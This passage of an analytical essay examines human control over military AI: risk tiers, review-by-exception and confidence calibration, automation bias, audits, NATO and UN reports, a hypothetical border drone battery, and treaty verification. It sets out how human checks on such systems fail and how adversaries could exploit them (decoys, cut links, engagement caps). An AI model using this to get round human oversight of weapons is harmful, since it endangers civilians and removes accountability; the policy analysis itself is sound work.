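A force could let a battery fire at incoming missiles while an operator watches, require an officer's approval for each attack on an unoccupied vehicle, and require two officers to approve each attack on a person. A missile leaves only seconds to decide, but a man on a roof may still be there in ten minutes, and nobody can undo an attack on him. The American exemption for supervised base defences already distinguishes between objects and people.

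The available staff also matter. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) treats control as varying with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines involved. A tier that is safe with an experienced crew may therefore be too permissive when two trainees are on duty.

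Risk tiers can fail because software usually has to classify an object before anyone knows which tier applies. The Patriot software classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so a tiered system would have given the aircraft the light supervision meant for missiles.

Commanders can reduce this danger by assigning tiers partly by location. Anything in a civilian air corridor would then need individual approval, however the software classified it. An enemy who learned of the rule would send drones down the corridor, and the defenders would have to close it to civilian traffic or accept slower fire there.

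### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

In review by exception, the software handles the cases it scores as certain and passes the rest to a person. The phrase "human by exception" in the British targeting slides could describe this. The approach saves reviewers a lot of time, but it depends on the software's certainty scores being reliable.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the actual success rate, so that about 90 of every 100 proposals scored at 90 per cent are right. Reviewers need calibrated scores, but they also need the scores to be lower for wrong proposals than for right ones. Software that is right nine times in ten and gives every proposal a score of 90 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its scores to find the errors.

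In the earlier example, ten reviewers had 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 proposals. If 100 of those proposals are wrong and the reviewers check everything but catch only half of the errors, 50 remain. If the software instead sends them only its 200 most doubtful proposals, they have 36 minutes for each and might catch 80 per cent of the errors they see.

| | Errors among the 200 doubtful cases | Errors caught | Errors left |
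|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check all 1,000 | – | 50 | 50 |
| By exception, with useful scores | 90 | 72 | 28 |
| By exception, with meaningless scores | 20 | 16 | 84 |

On these assumptions, review by exception leaves fewer errors only if at least 63 of the 100 wrong proposals are among the 200 doubtful ones. The count excludes correct proposals that reviewers reject by mistake.

The most dangerous errors may be those the software makes with high confidence. The US Air Force's overconfident experimental program would have sent few of its mistakes to a reviewer. A clear image can also match an outdated record, as may have happened with the school at Minab. And an enemy can build decoys that look like textbook examples of a target.

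The headquarters can partly address this by also sending reviewers a random sample of the confident cases. A sample of 40 from the other 800 proposals will contain four errors on average if the scores are meaningless, but usually one or none if they are useful, so the headquarters will probably discover meaningless scores on the first day. The sample is too small to catch most individual mistakes, so it does more to prevent errors on later target lists than on that day's list.

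People may also perform badly when they have little to do between exceptions. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" in car automation, between systems that need the driver's full attention and those that can drive themselves under set conditions. A car in this valley drives well enough that the driver may stop watching, but it still needs the driver. They cite an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver on board. The accident investigation focused on the safety driver's complacency.

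### Changing what reviewers see and do first

Cowen and Williams want screens to set out each element of a decision and make the user criticise it, try alternatives and plan for what might go wrong. They predict that this would greatly reduce automation bias but offer no measurements. For a proposed strike on a building, the screen might show the software's confidence score next to the date of the last image and any civilian address listed at the site. Evidence against the strike should come from a different source than the one used to nominate the target, because otherwise both may contain the same mistake.

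Reviewers could also judge the image before seeing the software's label. The cadets at West Point worked in that order and seldom followed wrong advice. But every participant in the experiment did so, so it can't establish whether the order helped. If this step added 20 seconds per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take more than five and a half extra hours of staff time.

A headquarters can test whether human review works by planting known errors. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A headquarters could do the same with false targets, as long as its software removes them before an approval can reach a weapon. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 false targets, their measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 36 and 81 per cent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range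 narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent, so a headquarters would need weeks of tests to learn much about a single reviewer.

It could also cap nominations at the number its staff can check properly, which was 60 an hour for the ten reviewers. The software would still choose which 60 they saw, and a commander under attack might lift the cap. That might be the right decision, but the commander would have to order it and take responsibility for the shorter checks.

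These measures do little for an operator who has five seconds to decide, because reading contrary evidence takes longer than that. They suit target lists and planning, while close-in air defence has to depend mainly on limits set beforehand.

### Training crews and auditing their decisions

Training matters in planning, though most arguments about keeping humans in the loop leave it out. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026) reports on a workshop about headquarters that coordinate forces across domains such as land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It calls cultural adaptation, knowledge of the system, trust and training "essential enablers" of human–machine teamwork. Staff in these headquarters may have hours or days to work on a plan. A planner who knows that the software underestimates how long engineers need to build a bridge can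 correct the timetable before any troops move.

The workshop's conclusions are expert judgments, and they leave open how much training is enough. The Patriot crews' experience shows that an army can change what it teaches without giving soldiers enough time to become proficient.

An audit would give a random sample of approvals and refusals to people with more time and other sources. Examining 30 of a day's 1,000 decisions for an hour each would occupy about four auditors. They could look for reviewers who approve everything, targets that several shifts misjudged in the same way, and hours when the checks became too short. Boardman and McNeish recommend this kind of feedback throughout a system's life, especially after engineers retrain its model or a force takes it somewhere new. They also want staff to be able to report mistakes and loss of control.

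An audit comes too late to help anyone killed in the strike it examines. It may also fail to establish what happened, because auditors who consult the same outdated database will repeat its error, and it may be impossible to find out who was in a destroyed building. Audits can help prevent later mistakes, but only if the commander is willing to slow operations when the results are bad.

### NATO's study of 17 methods

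*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), a technical report from NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), concludes that no single method is enough to maintain human control. The research group, called HFM-330 after NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel, had worked on the subject for about four years. The report is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

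Boardman and McNeish name 15 members: five from Germany, three from the United States, two each from Britain and the Netherlands, and one each from France, Sweden and Australia. They worked at defence laboratories, universities, the German research organisation Fraunhofer, NASA and a private research company. None is listed as working at an operational command, so the group knew more about designing systems for people than about running a battery under attack.

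Its 17 methods range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, according to Nordic Defence Sector, a trade publication. The group treats control as the work of a whole system of people, technology and institutions. It classifies control by asking three questions:

- When do people exercise it, in real time or beforehand?
- Who exercises it, one person or several?
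- Do they influence the system directly or indirectly?

Human control can be direct, as when an operator vetoes a shot in real time, or indirect, as when a government writes rules of engagement months earlier for people and software to apply.

The group connects the methods in a "bow-tie" model, which Flemisch and colleagues explain in detail in a chapter. Six of the chapter's ten writers were members of HFM-330. The critical situation, such as a drone approaching an operator and a battery, is at the knot of the tie. The layers widen from there, into the past on one side and the future on the other, to include connected systems, organisations, societies, the Earth and even space. For example, a government agrees a rule, instructors teach it, engineers build it into software, a crew applies it within seconds, and a court may later judge the result.

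This helps planners see that a failure at the knot may have begun years earlier in a contract or in training. But Flemisch and colleagues call the diagram "a rough mindmap", and it doesn't rank the methods or predict how many errors each would prevent.

The finding that no solution is universal is convincing because the remedies fail in different circumstances. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) had already reached this conclusion and recommended combining methods from several design traditions. But the finding is an expert judgment, and a commander still needs to know which three or four methods to fund first. NATO STO acknowledges this gap in its summary of a separate symposium, where it calls for robust measures of human control and warns of human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)".

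The group drafted sample requirements that engineers could test. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do and act. The brackets mark a blank for each project to fill in. Another requires enough information about the likely future situation in which the system will act without supervision. If developers had to fill in these blanks before signing a contract, they would have to specify how much control people would have over the system.

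### The AutoPractices toolkit

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) focuses on the daily habits of people who buy, build, test and use these systems. The University of Southern Denmark published it with the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The team used a survey, interviews and workshops to collect suggestions from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political work, and asked them to review the draft.

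The toolkit covers nine stages, from the period before development to a system's review, reuse or retirement, and makes four main recommendations:

- Set the purpose and limits of a system early.
- Keep information flowing between the people who work on it at different stages.
- Educate and train everyone involved, including policymakers and testers.
- Turn the suggested practices into concrete steps for each institution and system.

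These recommendations apply to weapons and also to decision-support software, which several national policies do not cover. The toolkit also warns that some existing practices seem to make people accept a smaller role in the use of force, even though no one intends this. For instance, an office that buys software before deciding how many people will check its output may have no posts for them.

Like the NATO study, the toolkit reports what experts recommend and does not measure the results. Its participants favoured different approaches, and two of them, Hepworth and Assaad, want to replace meaningful human control with command. The participants still agreed on practical steps, which suggests that armed forces can improve training and testing without first settling the definition of control. The team expects to have to revise some practices as AI agents spread.

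### A drone defence on the border

Suppose a NATO member places a battery of interceptors on a 20-kilometre stretch of its border. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would keep target selection with people, but this battery protects against drones that may leave no time for individual approval. The commander, a lawyer and the civil aviation authority agree these invented limits:

- Target: drones with a wingspan under four metres, flying below 1,000 metres at 60 to 250 kilometres an hour. The battery may never fire automatically at people, vehicles or crewed aircraft.
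- Area: a strip five kilometres deep on the member's own side of the border, excluding the surroundings of a civilian airfield.
- Duration: two hours, after which the commander must renew the order.
- Number: 30 interceptions.

Two operators in a distant bunker can stop any shot. If the battery's camera can't confirm an object's wingspan, an operator must approve the shot. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour crosses the strip in 100 seconds, and the battery can launch an interceptor every four seconds.

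If the link fails, the battery is allowed to finish engaging drones that were already on the operators' screens, but not to start on new ones. The risk is that an operator was about to veto one of those shots. Automatic fire ends within about 100 seconds. After that, a soldier at the battery has to approve each interception, and if nobody is there, the drones get through.

An enemy who knows the rule will try to cut the link before attacking. The battery doesn't move, so the army can connect it by buried cable, which radio jamming won't affect, although saboteurs could cut it. Cowen and Williams also recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system warns its operators as conditions get worse and reduces automation before it fails. If the connection weakened, the soldier would go to the console while the operators could still explain what was happening.

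**A civilian aircraft enters the area.** Its pilot is lost and crosses the strip at 170 kilometres an hour and a height of 300 metres, with the transponder switched off. The speed and height are both within the limits for firing. In clear weather the camera measures a wingspan of 11 metres, so the battery holds its fire. In fog the camera can't measure the wingspan, so the case goes to an operator, who can call air traffic control.

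But every drone is a doubtful case in fog. Suppose classification and the interceptor's flight leave 60 of the 100 seconds for judgment, and an operator needs 12 seconds for each object. Two operators can judge ten objects in that time. If 25 arrive together, 15 will cross before anyone has judged them. The commander could prepare for this by asking the aviation authority to close the airspace on foggy days and letting the battery fire at anything that fits the other limits. That would protect the base better, but the battery might fire on a lost pilot who doesn't know that the airspace is closed.

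The limits also can't account for something nobody considered. Suppose a hospital started sending blood by drone that morning, and its drone matches the size, height and speed at which the battery may fire. An operator might recognise the drone in time, or the commander might learn of the flights at the next renewal if the routine includes a call to the aviation authority. Otherwise the battery shoots the drone down, even though all the equipment works as the commander intended, and a patient may have to wait for blood. That is serious, but the harm would be much worse if the limits had allowed automatic fire at crewed aircraft. Since a commander can't foresee every mistake, the limits should ensure that even the worst likely one is tolerable.

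**The raid exceeds the cap.** Forty-five drones arrive over three minutes, and the cap is 30 interceptions. An alarm sounds after the 20th interception, 40 seconds before the battery reaches the cap, and the commander has that long to decide whether to extend it. Cameras can show whether the first 20 shots hit real drones or false radar tracks created by jamming. If the drones were real, the commander can authorise 15 more interceptions and the battery keeps firing without a pause. If the commander doesn't answer, the battery stops after 30 and the remaining 15 drones get through.

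The enemy could exploit the cap by sending 30 cheap decoys first. A higher cap would make that harder but would allow more wrong shots if the software failed. The right cap depends on how many interceptors the battery has, what it protects and how reliably someone answers the alarm.

The army can now supply some of the figures NATO left blank, allowing 12 seconds to judge a doubtful object and 40 seconds to decide on the cap. It can test both figures in a simulator by adding lost aircraft and false tracks at unexpected moments, including at four in the morning. If operators usually need 20 seconds for a doubtful object, the two of them can judge only six in a minute, and the army will need more operators or a deeper strip, or will have to expect the battery to stop less in fog.

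## Could agreements with rivals reduce the pressure?

If NATO and a rival would each automate only because they expected the other to, a limit that each trusted the other to keep could allow both to hold back. Diplomats have discussed limits at the United Nations for more than ten years, and governments have signed voluntary declarations. No agreement so far legally requires a state to have a person approve or supervise each attack.

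### What the UN's experts agreed

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted "elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure that people use these weapons in line with the law of armed conflict, and that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

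The chair's summary mentions no duty to approve each attack. Italy's delegate said people could exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly. Hours before the group adopted the text, Türkiye stated for the record that the text did not require "constant direct human control", according to another United Nations transcript. On these readings, a commander who sets limits in advance could comply, as one could under the British and Dutch policies.

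The experts also agreed, for now, on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. A draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described it as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In den Bosch explained that the adopted version depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. As in the American directive, the definition covers a drone that picks its own targets from a class, such as tanks, but may not cover one sent against a specific group that officers have identified.

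Some of the provisions lost in the final bargaining concerned human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, nor does it refer to a weapon's design and development. NATO's own principles include three of those four qualities, so the UN text sets a lower standard for weapons than the allies have already promised one another. Panama's delegate also regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

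### The November conference

The experts' text went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency.

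The conference instead launched the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Anews reports that the experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

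Both descriptions are fair. The experts' task is now to produce an instrument, while their previous mandate covered only its elements. But any party can still block a binding protocol in 2028, and a protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, perhaps through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that called for negotiations. In 1997, governments frustrated by the CCW's slow progress negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines outside it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use and sale, but it would give NATO little reassurance about Russia if Russia stayed out.

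### How NATO's members split

NATO had no common position in Geneva. Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven countries that made the proposal. In 2025, Norway and Bulgaria had joined Belgium in backing a working paper whose supporters said they were ready to move towards negotiations (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025). The other positions below come mainly from the September transcripts.

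| NATO member | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Belgium | Formal negotiations on a binding instrument |
| France | Could accept a mandate to negotiate, but was willing to settle for one that everyone would support |
| Italy | A common approach that would lead towards international regulation |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support, inside the CCW |
| United States | More expert work over several years, and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
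| Türkiye | No step towards a binding instrument |

Britain had earlier held that existing law was enough, but it joined the November consensus, according to UA.News. The new mandate is to consider whether states need to codify or develop the law, so joining the consensus did not commit Britain to a treaty.

If some allies accepted a protocol and others did not, they could still fight together. They already do so despite having different rules on cluster munitions, which many NATO members have banned and the United States has not. But a commander would have to keep track of another difference between the batteries in one sector.

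### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia are among the states that consider existing law sufficient, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March. A serious argument for this view is that the duties to spare civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented. A commander who sends a drone into a busy town when it cannot distinguish a tank from a bus is probably already breaking the law. New rules based on today's technology might soon be out of date, or might ban a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the alternative.

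In September, American delegates asked for more work to clarify how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts all others, Anews reports. The ICRC argues that users who struggle to predict and limit a weapon's effects will also struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians. Existing law would require the commander in the earlier loitering munition example to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify whether the munition may search for 20 minutes or four hours. Two armies could set different limits and each believe it was acting lawfully.

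The parties to the CCW have added a specific ban to general law before. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, although they could have relied on the older rule against unnecessary suffering. That ban was easier to agree on because few armies thought they needed such lasers, whereas many now want autonomous drones.

Existing law may be enough for a court to judge the worst attacks. It does less to reduce the pressure to automate, because NATO can't tell from it which uses of autonomy a rival has given up. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would make one such use clear, if NATO could believe that the rival was complying.

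### Voluntary declarations and summits

Governments have found it easier to agree on texts that are not legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, including most NATO members. International summits on responsible military AI have produced three other texts, and leaders have made separate statements about nuclear weapons.

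| Text | What it asks of people | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Armed forces should train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias | China and Russia |
| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | People should remain responsible for decisions that involve AI | Russia, which was not invited |
| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | The same, with human control over nuclear decisions | China and Russia |
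| Summit in A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | People should be responsible for AI-powered weapons, under a clear chain of command | The United States, China and Russia |
| American, British and French nuclear statement, 2022 | People should control every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use | China and Russia |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Every other nuclear power |

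The Political Declaration's provision on automation bias covers people who approve the use of military AI as well as those who operate it, so it applies to an officer who signs off a target list. Many rules on autonomous weapons leave such officers out. But the provision says only that states "should" train them, and it sets no minimum time for review and no test of whether the training works, so a one-day course might satisfy it. The declaration can help allies adopt similar habits, but China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it gives NATO no promise from either.

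Support for the summit texts has shrunk. The United States and China both endorsed the text from The Hague, but China declined to endorse the one from Seoul. In A Coruña, Reuters reported, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

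### Nuclear weapons

Rivals have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment that provides for no inspections, and Biden left office two months later.

The Lima wording is also narrower than the American, British and French statement of 2022, which covers actions that inform the decision. Under it, a president could personally order a launch after software had detected an attack, judged it real and recommended a response. The president might have only a few minutes to decide and no independent way to check the warning. The 2022 wording would also require human control over the early-warning step at which Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction.

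Both presidents probably gave up little in the Lima statement, since neither country had shown any wish to let a machine order a nuclear strike. Still, it shows that the two governments can agree on a specific decision that people, not machines, should make. They would find it harder to agree on conventional weapons, which both expect to use in large numbers and at high speed.

### Why control is hard to verify

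Inspectors can count missile silos, and a government needs months or years to build more. A requirement for human approval is much harder to inspect, because a force could show inspectors a drone that has it and replace the software hours later. Inspectors would have to examine the software, check that every drone was running the same version, and keep coming back.

Few armed forces would let inspectors examine their software, because it would reveal which objects a drone can recognise, and so how to hide from it or fool it. Before the September text was adopted, Türkiye stated that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Other allies have the same reason to refuse, especially if the inspectors might be Russian.

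Even with complete access to the software, inspectors could not fully verify human control. A program may require an officer's approval without recording whether the officer examined the target, and inspectors cannot tell from the program how many targets a headquarters will send that officer during a war. For decision-support systems such as Maven, the number of targets and whether the officer examines them matter more than whether the approval step exists.

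### What states could check

One partial answer is to check individual attacks afterwards. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep sealed records of how people had controlled their weapons. In outline, such a scheme could work like this:

1. For each attack, the system records the time, the information on the operator's screen and the operator's commands.
2. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the record. If anyone later alters the record, the code no longer matches.
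3. The state gives the code to a neutral body straight away but keeps the record secret.
4. If an attack causes a dispute, the state opens that one record, and investigators calculate the code again and compare.

The record might show that a target appeared on the screen at 14:03:10 and that the operator approved it four seconds later. Investigators would learn about one attack without seeing the rest of the force's data. But a matching code proves only that nobody has changed the record since the state deposited the code. A state could falsify the record beforehand, deposit nothing for an attack it wanted to hide, or refuse to open the file. The Pentagon's delay in publishing its report on the Minab school shows how reluctant a government can be to release even its own findings.

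States could also limit things that satellites and radar can see, such as where armed drones are based or how many fly together. Suppose NATO and Russia both agreed to keep attack drones at least 30 kilometres from a stretch of border. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would need ten minutes to reach the border, compared with 100 seconds from five kilometres away. Both sides would have more time to check an alarm, and neither would have to show the other its software.

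The distance limit would disadvantage a small country more than a large one. Estonia, for example, has much less room than Russia to move its defences back. Small drones are also easy to hide. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled close to them in lorries. The limit would therefore work better for controlling larger drones and regular patrols than for preventing a planned surprise attack.

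Agreeing to give advance notice is easier. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. NATO and Russia could do the same before they test large groups of autonomous drones near a border, so that duty officers on the other side don't mistake an exercise for an attack. A government could still announce an exercise as cover for an attack, so the other side would have to keep watching the drones.

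A hotline is too slow to stop the first seconds of a flash war, but it could prevent a second exchange of fire if each side had capped the number of shots its systems could fire without a new order. Once the systems reached that cap and stopped, an officer could call to explain that jamming had caused the first shot. This works only if the other side answers the call. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

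Together, these measures could reduce accidents and expose some violations, but none could assure NATO that a rival would keep requiring human approval in a major war.

### Restraint without an agreement

NATO does not need a treaty to limit its own use of automation. As in the earlier game, keeping human approval is its better choice wherever the harm from accidents under automation would outweigh the benefits, and strikes on buildings are the clearest case.

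The history of biological weapons supports this argument but also shows its limits. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for Moscow, and most governments later joined a treaty that banned them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Nixon's decision was still defensible, because his advisers doubted that the weapons were of much military use and the United States had other ways to deter an attack. Giving up something the country depended on, as an air base depends on automatic missile defence, would have been much riskier.

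The allies could publish a rule that a person must approve each strike on a building or on people, except in self-defence. Chinese and Russian planners could not verify that the allies were following it, and they could point to the new American doctrine, under which AI would start actions while humans monitor. But parliaments, courts and journalists in NATO countries could hold leaders to a public rule, which would make it harder to break than a secret one.

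Critics can object that an enemy would learn from a public rule where NATO is slow and would put its missile launchers in warehouses. This is a real disadvantage if a launcher can drive out, fire and return before anyone approves a strike. Delegating approval to officers in advance would reduce that disadvantage but not remove it.
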